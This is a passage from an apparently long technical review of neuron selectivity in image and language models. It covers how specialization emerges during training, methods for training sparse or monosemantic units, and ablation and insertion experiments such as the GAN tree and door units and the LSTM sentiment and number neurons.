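The premise that networks start out nearly linear has better support. In *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) found that a linear classifier could account for almost all of the improvement in a network's performance during the initial epochs. The network retained this classifier as training continued. However, their result concerns the function the whole network computes, so it does not show that early layers carry the class signals.

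Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) found a similar peak with a different measure in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*. They estimated how well a person could predict a unit's response after seeing images that do and do not activate it, using a program that judges image similarity in place of the person. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet for 100 epochs, the average score jumped to about 0.93 in the first epoch, then declined while accuracy rose.

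Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that the network first learns detectors for colors and simple shapes, because these are easy to learn and weakly associated with certain classes. It later replaces them with more complex detectors that people find harder to understand. This fits the idea of early shortcuts, but the jump in interpretability came mostly from later layers, and early layers showed no improvement at first. The rise in selectivity that ResNet-50's early modules showed therefore didn't make their units easier to understand by this measure.

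*Network Dissection* gives some reason to doubt that simple detectors turn into complex ones. It followed the fifth convolutional layer of an AlexNet over 2.4 million training steps and found no evidence that detectors switched from one category of concept to another. But it followed only one layer of a different network, and a change within the first epoch would be easy to miss.

### Language models

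No study appears to have tracked the class selectivity index through the training of a language model. Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How Syntax Specialization Emerges in Language Models*, note that how specialized neurons develop in these models was still largely unknown. In the available studies, which use other measures, specialization mostly increases or persists rather than peaking and then declining.

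*TopK Language Models* (2025) tracked entropy in a 24-layer transformer designed to have sparse activations. The lowest entropies fell during training, so the most specialized neurons became more specialized. This is weak evidence about the average neuron, and the sparse design may have contributed to the drop.

In *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) studied neurons whose values before the activation function have a distribution far from Gaussian. They call these Wasserstein neurons, after the distance they use to measure this difference. In the Pythia models, the neurons that were least Gaussian at the end of training had already become distinctive within about 25,000 steps, or 50 billion tokens, and changed relatively little afterwards.

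These neurons also became more important during training. Kong and colleagues set the negative values of the same 5% of neurons to zero at a series of checkpoints of a 1.4-billion-parameter model, then tested whether the model still preferred grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones. The intervention caused more errors the further the neurons' distributions were from Gaussian. Interventions on other neurons showed little or no such trend.

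Differences in method could explain why this looks like the opposite of the result for ResNet-50's early modules. Kong and colleagues tracked neurons selected at the end of training, so they would have missed any that were distinctive only early in training. The averages for ResNet-50 included every unit. A model that has barely learned grammar also has little grammatical accuracy to lose, so early interventions could not reduce it much.

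*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) examines how many neurons a model relies on for subject-verb agreement, such as choosing "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". It covers a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters and ten copies of one with 410 million. All the models learned agreement within the first 2% of training. The smaller models had a median accuracy of 96.9% at that point and 91.7% at the end of training.

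At each checkpoint, Yao and colleagues ranked neurons by their estimated contribution and counted how many of the top ones were needed to control at least half of the effect. They tested this by mean ablation and by swapping in activations from a sentence with the opposite grammatical number. The number of neurons needed generally fell until about halfway through training, although accuracy hardly changed. In the larger model, it fell from 42 at step 8,000 to 21 at step 18,000, then rose to 41 by step 50,000. These counts are rough because the method tests only powers of two and interpolates between them.

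By the end of training, 18 neurons and one attention head carried most of the effect in the larger model. The ten neurons that act on the subject respond strongly to plural subjects, but about as weakly to singular ones as to words that are not nouns. Yao and colleagues suggest that the early, diffuse group serves as a scaffold for a smaller and more specialized one, but they have no tested explanation for the change. According to them, *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) had already found that the components behind a skill can change while the method of computation stays the same.

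The closest equivalent to the timed penalty in a language model applies to attention heads rather than neurons. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) studied BERT heads that focus on grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. They penalized this pattern for different lengths of time and compared the models after 100,000 steps.

| Training | Loss | Accuracy on grammatical pairs |
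|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 74% |
| Pattern penalized throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Pattern penalized for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |
| Pattern rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |

Briefly suppressing the grammatical pattern early in training slightly improved the loss, although the advantage faded with longer training. Chen and colleagues attribute the improvement to a competing strategy that the model learns more easily without the pattern. Models did worst when the suppression penalty ended at around 6,000 steps, while they were partway through learning this strategy.

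As with ResNet-50, a short early penalty did no lasting harm and a permanent one did. However, Chen and colleagues always began the penalty at the start of training, so their experiments do not show whether BERT could do without the pattern after learning it, as ResNet-50 could do without much of its selectivity after the first epoch.

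## Training for sparse activations and dedicated units

Training for a higher class selectivity index lowered accuracy in every network that Leavitt and Morcos tested. Other researchers have used different methods to make units respond more narrowly, usually to make networks easier to interpret. Most of these methods limit how many units or connections a network can use at once, while training determines what each unit responds to.

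### Few active units or one class per unit

Suppose a layer has four units and processes four photographs. The numbers are invented, with 1 for active and 0 for silent.

| Unit | White cat indoors | Black cat outdoors | White dog outdoors | Black dog indoors | Class selectivity index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White fur | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Black fur | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Indoor scene | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
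| Outdoor scene | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Each photograph activates only two units, and each unit is easy to describe. But every unit is active for one cat and one dog, so its index is zero. If two cat units and two dog units replaced these four, each photograph would still activate two units, but every index would be 1. The new layer would carry less information because it could no longer distinguish one cat from the other. In a layer of four cat units, every index would also be 1, even though a cat would activate all four units.

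A network limited to two active units per photograph can use either units for single classes, such as cats or dogs, or units for features that many classes share, such as fur, wheels or edges. A reward for class selectivity favours the single-class units and works against units for shared features, which later layers may need. Sparse activity could therefore be nearly harmless even though rewarding class selectivity lowers accuracy. However, none of the studies below compares training for sparsity with training for class selectivity in the same network, and sparsity has drawbacks of its own.

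### Filters assigned to classes

The closest of these methods to "one class per unit" comes from Liang, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters*. They placed a set of gates after a network's last convolutional layer, one for each pairing of a filter with a class. If a training image shows a plane, the network multiplies each filter's output by that filter's gate for planes, a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the gates along with the weights to minimize

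loss = cross-entropy without gates + λ₁ × cross-entropy with gates + λ₂ × penalty on the sum of the gates

Every filter keeps a gate of 1 for at least one class, and the penalty pushes its other gates toward zero. The gates depend on the label, so the network cannot use them on new images. During training they reveal the label, because only the plane filters are open when the image shows a plane. But the same weights also have to classify images without the gates, which works best if the plane filters barely activate on images of other classes.

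| Network and images | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, gated training |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 91.7% | 91.9% |
| ResNet152, six kinds of animal | 84.5% | 85.2% |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 69.8% | 67.8% |

The ImageNet network lost about 2 points of accuracy, although Liang and colleagues say their training doesn't sacrifice accuracy. The layer with dedicated filters had only 512 of them for 1,000 classes, so dedicating filters to classes was harder than on CIFAR-10.

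They measured narrowness by the mutual information between a filter's average activation and the presence of a class, using the highest-scoring class for each filter. On CIFAR-10 the average rose from 0.11 to 0.16. A filter that identified one class perfectly would score about 0.33 in nats, the unit their software uses, so the typical filter was still far from perfect. The ImageNet scores, 0.55 and 0.63, cannot be the same quantity, because mutual information with one of 1,000 equally common classes is always below 0.01 nats.

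The filters became important for their classes. When Liang and colleagues removed those with a plane gate above 0.5, the CIFAR-10 network could no longer recognise planes. An ordinary network could still recognise planes after losing the 10% of filters that responded most strongly to them. The comparison is imperfect because the two tests chose filters by different rules. After gated training, the remaining filters probably can't substitute for the removed ones because they respond mainly to other classes.

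### Softmax linear units

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the activation function of a language model's MLP layers. Instead of the usual GELU, each layer multiplies its list of values x by their softmax:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

The softmax makes large activations in a layer suppress small ones, so an input of (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). An input with one large value, such as (4, 0, 0, 0), barely changes, but (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to a quarter of its size. The function therefore favours features represented by a single neuron over features spread across many.

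On its own, the change made models perform like ordinary ones that were 30% to 50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by adding LayerNorm, which shifts a layer's activations to a mean of zero and rescales them to a standard spread. The models then performed like ordinary ones within about 5% of their size, at sizes up to 50 billion parameters.

Some of the paper's authors looked at passages that strongly activated a neuron, without knowing which model the neuron came from. They spent a minute or two on each neuron and called it interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to 60%. In the 64-layer model it rose only from 33% to 42%. With 60 neurons from each version, the difference is about five neurons, which could easily be chance.

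LayerNorm also allowed features to go unnoticed. The softmax divides all of a layer's values by the same number, and LayerNorm cancels any such division. An input of (1, 1, 0, 0) becomes (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0) after the softmax step, but LayerNorm turns this into (1, 1, −1, −1), the same result as for an input of (4, 4, 0, 0). A feature spread over several neurons can therefore look weak in the activations before LayerNorm and still reach later layers at full strength.

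Elhage and colleagues found signs of this in a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". One of them sorted about a thousand examples taken before and after LayerNorm. Far more of the weak activations were unrelated to the two words after LayerNorm than before it. The sorting was informal and unblinded, but the result fits the rise in performance when they added LayerNorm. They concluded that the method makes some features easier to read and probably makes others harder to find.

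They later became more pessimistic about the ratings too, because a neuron's strongest activations are a poor guide to its weaker ones. The same was true of the monarch butterfly unit in AlexNet.

In a one-layer model, Elhage and colleagues could calculate a neuron's effect on the output from its weights. A neuron that responded to base64 text (data encoded as strings of letters, digits and a few symbols) raised the probability of random mixed-case strings and lowered that of common English words. The study did not delete neurons or set their values.

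### Keeping only the largest activations

*TopK Language Models* fixes the number of active units directly. At the end of every layer except the last two, the model keeps the 64 largest of the residual stream's 1,024 or 2,048 coordinates and sets the rest to zero. Training introduces this limit gradually. Rotating the stream would change which coordinates it keeps, so the design creates a privileged basis.

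One of the paper's two measures of narrowness is token entropy, which resembles the entropy used to find language-specific neurons but covers every token in the vocabulary and accounts for how strongly each one activates the unit. It was about 6 to 7 in the sparse layers and 9.3 to 9.5 in the earliest layers of an ordinary model. If these are natural logarithms, 6.5 corresponds to activity spread evenly over about 700 tokens, and 9.4 to about 12,000. Units in the sparse layers are narrower, but most still respond to many more words than one. The comparison is also uncertain because the formula requires non-negative values, and an ordinary residual stream contains many negative ones.

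Semantic entropy is meant to show whether a unit's preferred tokens have related meanings. The calculation takes the tokens that activate the unit most, finds the similarity between each pair of their embeddings (the vectors that represent them), and computes the entropy of the distribution of similarities. Semantic entropy fell from about 4.3 to between 3.0 and 3.7. However, a low value shows only that the similarities are close to one another, so a set of equally unrelated tokens would score as well as a set of synonyms.

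Performance fell more than the paper suggests. In the biggest model, perplexity on held-out text rose from 9.3 to 11.6. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of four-choice school science questions, fell from 64% to 33%, when guessing would give 25%, although the paper describes accuracy on benchmarks as competitive.

To test causation, the researchers added a constant to one unit at every position while the model continued "Once upon a time". Raising a unit they had labelled "number" produced almost only number words, and raising one labelled "history" produced a passage about Greeks and Romans. These examples suggest that raising a single unit can be enough to change the topic. They don't show that the model needs either unit, because the researchers didn't delete them. The researchers also picked these units for their low semantic entropy, so other units may not behave the same way.

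### Sparse weights and small circuits

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) restricted the connections between units. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. A neuron with only a few input and output connections has less opportunity to mix unrelated concepts.

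They also kept only about one activation in four at many points in the model. This improved the trade-off between performance and readability, but stricter limits made the trade-off worse. The kurtosis of the residual stream rose as the weights became sparser. Adam can produce high kurtosis, but all these models used a version of it, so Adam alone cannot explain the increase.

Gao and colleagues judged readability mainly by the size of circuits rather than by the tuning of single units. They wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible next tokens, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest set of units that could perform the task while every other unit stayed at its mean activation. The circuits in their model had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary model with the same loss on code.

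The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron is positive for both kinds of opening mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. The second neuron is easy to understand, but the class selectivity index handles it badly because it responds to two categories with opposite signs.

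Another circuit represents a list's nesting depth as the size of one activation, which it computes by averaging over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The complete model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This successful prediction of a new error is better evidence that they understood the circuit than a plausible label for a unit would be.

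These are also the most thorough causal tests of the four methods. The circuits could still perform their tasks when all other units were held at their mean activations, and deleting only the circuit severely damaged performance. A stricter test, which replaced the other units' activations with values from random text, gave worse results in early experiments. The researchers worked out three circuits by hand, which were among the simplest and took about a day each.

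Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of comparable ability, and Gao and colleagues doubt that the method could ever produce a frontier model. Some units also remained polysemantic, especially in circuits for harder tasks. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models.

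### Whether language models benefit from monosemantic neurons

All four methods treat narrow units as desirable, at least for readability. Wang, Di and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Emergence*, proposed instead that large models perform better partly because they have fewer monosemantic neurons, and that training should suppress them. When they silenced a neuron for French in each of three Pythia models, with 70 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, the loss on French text rose less in the larger models.

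This is weak evidence for the proposal. A larger model may have more neurons that carry the same information, in which case losing one would matter less even if all of them were monosemantic. The evidence also doesn't show that the French neuron was harmful, since silencing that neuron raised the loss.

To find monosemantic neurons during training, Wang and colleagues score each activation z by its squared distance from the neuron's mean, divided by the neuron's variance:

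φ = (z − mean)² / variance

The average of φ² over all inputs is the neuron's kurtosis. Like kurtosis, the score can be just as high for a neuron that fires rarely and at random as for one that is selective for French. The method picks the highest-scoring neurons for each input and trains the network to activate them less and rely on them less. Wang and colleagues report that the method worked well on language, image and physics tasks.

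*Learning Towards Emergence*, a follow-up by Wang, Di and colleagues (2025), tested the score on neurons that an independent method had linked to particular features. The score was much higher when the feature was present. In random samples of 1,000 neurons from each of six Pythia models, neurons stood out less for their best feature as model size increased. Dravid and colleagues found the opposite trend for neurons that recur across independently trained models. Both could be true if a small group of neurons becomes more specialized while the typical neuron becomes less so.

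The follow-up also acknowledges that the 2023 method had little justification for how many neurons it suppressed, and that early in training a large activation may be a mistake rather than a learned response. It replaces the method with a penalty suited to pretraining and reports benefits in models with up to 2.8 billion parameters.

Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, argue for the opposite policy. They point out that on another measure, based on neurons' input weights and biases, monosemanticity does not change consistently with model size. By that measure, Pythia's 410-million-parameter model is more monosemantic than its 6.9-billion one, but its 1-billion model is less monosemantic than its 1.4-billion one.

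They then studied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour responses that people prefer. They added a penalty on correlated activations and tested it on three tasks with three Llama models, using GPT-3.5 to judge whether the responses were acceptable. DPO with the penalty produced a higher share of acceptable responses than plain DPO in all nine comparisons. In the task on toxic text, the share rose from 44% to 56% for Llama-2-7B, but only from 56% to 57% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

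However, the link to monosemantic neurons is doubtful. Yan and colleagues measured decorrelation by the angle between a layer's activation vectors for different inputs. Rotating the layer would leave these angles unchanged, but it could turn perfectly monosemantic neurons into neurons that respond to mixtures of concepts. Decorrelation therefore shows that a model represents inputs differently, but not that it gives each concept its own neuron. A penalty on the absolute size of activations, which encourages sparsity more directly, beat plain DPO in only five of the nine comparisons.

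The two policies conflict less directly than their names suggest. One discourages unusually large activations and the other discourages similar responses to different inputs, so a network could satisfy both. Yan and colleagues also attribute part of their gain to slower overfitting, which many kinds of penalty can produce regardless of their effect on individual neurons.

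## Selective units that control image models

Researchers trained the networks in the previous section to have narrow units. Ordinary image models also contain units that respond to trees, doors or faces. Some of the strongest evidence that such units matter comes from experiments in which researchers set the units' values by hand.

### Switching units off and on

Deleting a unit tests whether it is necessary for an effect, while forcing a high activation where it would normally be inactive tests whether it is sufficient. A unit with duplicates can be sufficient without being necessary. A unit can also be necessary without being sufficient. If an image generator could draw trees only when two units were active together, deleting either unit would remove the trees, but activating only one would not add any.

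Forcing a unit's activation can also create a combination of activations that never occurs when the model runs normally, and later layers may respond to it in ways unrelated to the unit's usual role. The evidence is therefore most convincing when turning units off removes an object and turning the same units on adds it.

In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) ran both tests on generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN has a generator, which turns a list of random numbers into an image, and a second network that learns to tell the generator's images from real photographs. Bau and colleagues studied generators trained on unlabelled photographs of churches, kitchens, bedrooms and other scenes.

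### Matching units to objects

They first looked for units that were active where a particular kind of object appeared in the generated image. They enlarged a unit's feature map to the size of the image and marked the area where the activation exceeded a threshold. A separate network, trained to label the pixels of photographs, marked the area covered by the object, such as a tree. The score was the intersection over union of the two areas. One unit in a dining-room generator scored 0.34 for tables. If the two areas were equally large, about half of each would overlap the other. The tables differed in color, material and viewing angle, so the unit was not tied to one pattern of pixels.

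The method's labels mostly agreed with people's. In one layer of a living-room generator, at least half of the annotators chose the same word for 201 of the 512 units. The method confidently labeled 154 of those units, and most raters accepted the label for 149 of them. The other five labels failed because annotators saw only the 20 images that activated a unit most, while the method used 1,000. One unit mostly highlighted sofas in its top images but ceilings in the larger sample.

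In an image generator, a unit selective for trees activates before the tree is drawn, so its tuning describes the model's output. Because the unit is part of the computation that produces the image, it is more likely to have a causal role than a unit in a classifier, whose output may not depend on much of what its units respond to. A causal role is still not guaranteed, since the same random input could activate this unit and cause other units to draw the tree.

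### Removing objects

To measure causation, Bau and colleagues switched a set of units off by setting them to zero, and on by setting them to their average activation where the object is present. They then computed

effect = (amount of the object with the units on − amount with them off) / amount in unaltered images

If trees normally cover 10% of the tested area, but 18% with the units on and 4% with them off, the effect is 1.4. The formula combines both tests, so a set of units can score well even if turning them off does nothing.

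Objects tended to depend on several units, and there are far too many sets of 20 among 512 units to test them all. Bau and colleagues instead gave each unit a weight between 0 and 1 that set how strongly to change its activation. They then adjusted the weights to maximize the effect on the object, with a penalty that favoured small sets. The search started from the intersection-over-union scores. The sets it found removed more trees than sets of the same size chosen by those scores alone, but the search had selected them partly for their effect.

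*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau et al., 2020) tests tuning more cleanly, because it ranks units in a church generator only by how well they matched trees. Setting the top 20 units (about 4% of the layer) to zero reduced tree pixels by 53.3% over 10,000 images. The buildings remained, and the generator filled in walls and windows that trees had hidden. The remaining tree pixels show that other units also contributed. Likewise, a kitchen generator often drew large windows while a unit that matched windows was inactive.

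Some objects were hard to remove. In the 2018 experiments, setting 20 units to zero removed most of the people, curtains and windows from conference rooms, but tables and chairs usually only shrank. Windows were just as hard to remove from bedrooms. Bau and colleagues suggest that the generators had learned to treat chairs as required in conference rooms and windows in bedrooms. Common objects may also have more units. The dining-room generator had 31 units in one layer that matched tables or their parts, and a living-room generator had 65 that matched sofas, so deleting 20 could leave many others to draw the object.

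The best-controlled result concerns visual flaws. Bau and colleagues spent about ten minutes looking at the ten images that activated each unit most and picking 20 units whose images contained obvious distortions. Setting those units to zero lowered the Fréchet Inception Distance, a measure of how much generated images differ statistically from real ones, from 43.16 to 27.14. Deleting 20 random units left it at 43.17. Raters judged the repaired images more realistic than the originals 72.4% of the time, compared with 49.9% after random deletions. The researchers calculated the distance using images that strongly activated the 20 units, so the improvement on typical images was probably smaller.

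### Adding doors

For the insertion test in the 2020 paper, Bau and colleagues chose the 20 units that best matched doors and set them to high values at one position in a church scene. The layer's feature maps are 8 by 8, so each position corresponds to a patch of 32 by 32 pixels in the image. The researchers repeated the test at every position in 10,000 images.

Doors appeared readily on buildings, especially where there was already a window, but hardly ever in the sky or on trees. Forcing the door units to the same values produced different doors in different places, each matching its building in size and style. Forcing these units is therefore enough to produce a door only where the activity of other units already fits one.

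*GAN Dissection* traced the suppression of misplaced doors to later layers. After a door was inserted at the fourth layer, the changes grew in the following layers and peaked at the twelfth. The effect on the last layers was larger near buildings than near trees or sky. Bau and colleagues could not explain how the later layers suppress the door.

### The units behind "ski resort"

The 2020 paper also covers a VGG-16 classifier trained on 365 kinds of scene. Bau and colleagues deleted each of the 512 units in its last convolutional layer in turn and ranked them by how much accuracy fell on one class. The four units that mattered most for ski resorts matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. The table shows balanced accuracy (the average of recall and specificity) after they deleted groups of units. Guessing gives 50%.

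| Units deleted | Balanced accuracy on ski resorts | Accuracy over all classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | Not reported |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The results were similar for other classes. Deleting the 20 most important units for a class reduced balanced accuracy to 53.0% on average, while deleting the other 492 units reduced it by only 3.6 percentage points.

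The balanced accuracy in the last row is modest. A network would score about the same, 77.7%, if it labelled every ski resort correctly but also applied the label to 45% of other scenes. The 20 remaining units may therefore have kept the network's tendency to answer "ski resort" better than its ability to reject other scenes.

This experiment also doesn't test tuning the way the tree experiment does, because Bau and colleagues ranked the units by damage and only then looked up what each one matched. They used separate images for the ranking and the final test, so chance cannot explain the damage. But the result doesn't show whether someone who started with a list of snow-selective units would have found the important ones.

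Units that were among the four most important for many classes matched concepts better than units important for one class or none. This is evidence against equating useful units with class-selective ones. A snow detector, for example, can help with several kinds of scene, which lowers its class selectivity index.

When an attack altered an image of a ski resort so that the network classified it as a bedroom, activity fell in the units for snow, mountains, houses and trees and rose in those for beds, heads and sofas. Across 1,000 attacked images, the units that changed most were those most important to the original class and the false one.

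### Filters for oriented lines

Class selectivity may also be the wrong kind of selectivity to test in early layers, where a filter that detects only vertical lines scores near zero on the class selectivity index.

Jumpei Ukita studied orientation-selective filters in *Causal importance of orientation selectivity for generalization in image recognition* (2018), using a seven-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 and a VGG16 trained on ImageNet. Deleting these filters from the lower layers substantially reduced accuracy on new images, and reduced it more than deleting unselective filters did.

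This is compatible with DeepMind's finding that class-selective units mattered least in early layers. Later layers can build shapes out of lines, so losing a line detector may affect every class, while an early unit that responds most to one class may provide little that later layers use. But Ukita's result doesn't show that narrow tuning itself makes a filter important, because orientation-selective filters may also respond more strongly overall. A fair comparison would match the selective and unselective filters for activity.

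### Face-selective units

In *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, Dobs, Martinez and colleagues trained a VGG-16 to recognise both faces and objects. Deleting a distinct set of face-specific filters selectively impaired face recognition. Training on two tasks is an obvious reason for the network to specialise, even though its designers had not divided it into two parts.

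Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, removed that reason. They trained an AlexNet on unlabeled ImageNet photographs to produce similar outputs for altered versions of the same photograph. They then used statistical tests, following a procedure from brain imaging, to find units that responded more to faces, bodies, scenes or written words than to other images. In the first fully connected layer, 35.7% of units were selective for one of these four categories, compared with 14.6% in an untrained network. The selectivity of the untrained network's units also did not hold on a second set of images.

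To measure how deleting units affects classification, Prince and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the network's final activations. The correct class was among this classifier's top five answers for 61.5% of images. They then set all the face-selective units in every layer to zero, without retraining anything. Top-five accuracy fell by an average of 53.2 percentage points in the ten most affected classes. When they zeroed the scene-selective units instead, accuracy on the same ten classes rose by 2.4 points. They chose the ten classes using one set of images and measured the changes in accuracy on another.

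ImageNet has no "face" class, and the classes affected by deleting face-selective units included dog breeds, seat belts and cradles. Deleting word-selective units harmed recognition of insects and padlocks. A unit's label therefore depends on the images used to find it, and its role in the network can be broader than the label suggests or rather different.

When Prince and colleagues deleted a group of units, accuracy fell more on classes that had activated the group more strongly, with an average correlation of −0.57 between activation and the change in accuracy. Part of this relationship comes from zero ablation itself, because setting an inactive unit to zero changes nothing. Deleting random groups of the same size caused no meaningful differences between classes, so the pattern depended on deleting units with similar tuning. The pattern also remained when the researchers deleted only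 the most face-selective 1% of units in each layer.

*Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2025) cautions that single-lesion experiments can mislead researchers about causes, even when two lesions have opposite effects. Prince and colleagues deleted one group of units at a time, so they would have missed any function that either the face units or the body units could perform alone.

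### Units that resemble place cells

The clearest negative result involves units that resemble the brain's navigation cells. Place cells are active when an animal is in a particular spot, head-direction cells when it faces a particular way, and border cells when it is near a wall. Luo, Mok and Love (2024), in *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, looked for similar units in networks trained only to recognise objects.

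They placed a virtual camera at 289 positions in a simulated room and recorded 24 views from each. They passed the images through VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, and trained linear decoders to predict the camera's position, its direction and its distance from the nearest wall. The decoders did far better than chance, even with untrained networks. Many units met neuroscientists' criteria for place, head-direction or border cells, and many met more than one.

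Luo and colleagues then excluded the units that best met each criterion and retrained the decoder on the rest. Accuracy barely changed, even when they excluded a large share of the units, and excluding random units had about the same effect. Excluding the units to which the original decoder gave the most weight reduced accuracy more, though some information remained. Luo and colleagues conclude that such cell types may be unnecessary for spatial cognition.

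Their experiment shows only that the other units contained the same information, because they retrained the decoder after each exclusion. It doesn't show how a system that already relied on the place-like units would perform without them. The networks also didn't use the camera's position to produce any output, so deleting units could not have disrupted navigation. Hayne and colleagues had already found units in image classifiers that carried information about a class without affecting the network's answer.

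Luo and colleagues did not test for grid cells, which are active at regularly spaced positions, so the result does not cover them either. Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, interpret grid cells as a precise code for path integration, which means tracking one's position by adding up one's movements, but a network that classifies separate photographs has no movements to add up.

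### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Basis for choosing units | Units deleted together | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's classifiers | Class selectivity | 1 | Average loss rose no more than for other units |
| Trees in a generator, Bau and colleagues | Match to trees | 20 of 512 | 53.3% fewer tree pixels |
| Ski resorts, Bau and colleagues | Damage to the class | 20 of 512 | Near-chance accuracy on the class |
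| Faces, Prince and colleagues | Response to faces | All face-selective units | Loss of 53.2 points on the ten worst-hit classes |
| Place-like units, Luo and colleagues | Resemblance to place cells | Up to a large share of a layer | Little change after retraining the decoder |

The outcome measure probably explains most of the contrast. Deleting the 20 ski-resort units lowered accuracy over all classes by only 0.7 points, whereas the positive results all come from outcomes related to what the units respond to, such as tree pixels or accuracy on particular classes. The positive results also come from models whose remaining parts stayed fixed. If Prince and colleagues had retrained their classifier after deleting the face units, it might have recovered much of its accuracy by using the other units.

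Group size matters because several units are often selective for the same object. The bed unit in the section on single classes shows that one unit can have a visible effect, but the large effects in the table required at least 20 units. Results from large groups are weaker evidence about any one unit, since a few units could cause most of the damage.

The search for tree units showed that choosing units by their effect finds more important units than choosing them by their tuning. The ski-resort result is therefore weaker evidence for selectivity than the tree and face results, even though the damage was severe.

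The kinds of selectivity worth testing depend on the layer. In a generator of living-room images, the first layer had almost no units that matched objects, layers 4 to 7 had many, and layers 10 and beyond mostly matched materials, edges and colors. In classifiers, this order is roughly reversed. Ranking units by their match to trees in a generator's last layers, or by class selectivity in a classifier's first layers, would therefore test for tuning that few units there have.

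## Selective neurons in language models

Researchers can test neurons in language models the same way they test units in image generators, by deleting them or forcing their values. They did this first in LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text in order and keeps a running memory, and later in transformers.

### The sentiment neuron

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained an LSTM with 4,096 units to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. They then fitted a simple classifier to the units to separate favourable from unfavourable reviews, and found one unit that tracked sentiment. On film reviews from IMDB, its values formed two distinct clusters, one positive and one negative. A threshold on this unit alone classified 92.30% of the reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units.

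Radford and colleagues also found that fixing this one unit was enough to set the tone of the text the model generated. With the unit fixed at 1, the model generated positive reviews of hammocks and trousers. With it fixed at −1, the model generated complaints about broken products, although some of these negative reviews included positive sentences.

OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) goes further and says that the neuron contains "almost all of the sentiment signal". The accuracy figures don't establish this, because other units could carry the same signal. Donnelly and Roegiest tested this claim in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations* (2019) by training new classifiers with and without the neuron.

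| Units available to the classifier | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Amazon | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 91.8% | 87.5% | 91.4% | 92.3% |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.9% | 87.0% | 90.7% | 91.8% |
| Only the sentiment neuron | 88.5% | 84.5% | 88.3% | 91.5% |

Removing the sentiment neuron lowered accuracy by at most 0.7 percentage points. On the Stanford data, a classifier that used 100 randomly chosen units usually did better than one that used only the sentiment neuron. Much of the sentiment information was therefore available in other units.

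These results don't contradict the writing experiment. Donnelly and Roegiest measured what the other units contain by removing the neuron from the inputs of a separate classifier and retraining that classifier. They did not delete the neuron from the language model and check whether the model could still write a consistently angry review. The neuron is sufficient to set the tone, but neither study shows whether it is necessary.

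Later models also represent sentiment in a simple way, but not necessarily in one neuron. In *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2024) found that a single direction, which can combine many units, mostly captures sentiment in a range of models. They showed by intervention that this direction affects the models' output.

### Two units for singular and plural

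The clearest early case of a necessary unit involves grammar. To continue "The boy near the cars" with "greets" rather than "greet", a model has to retain the information that "boy" is singular while it processes "cars". In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) tested an LSTM with two layers of 650 units. They set each of the 1,300 units to zero in turn and measured how often the model still gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one. Zeroing either of two units caused a notable drop in accuracy. The table leaves a cell blank where accuracy fell by less than 10%.

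| Sentences | Intact model | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The boy greets" | 100% | | |
| "The boys greet" | 100% | | |
| "The boy near the cars greets" | 87.2% | | 54.2% |
| "The boys near the car greet" | 92.0% | 48.0% | |
| Sentences from real text | 93.9% | 75.3% | |

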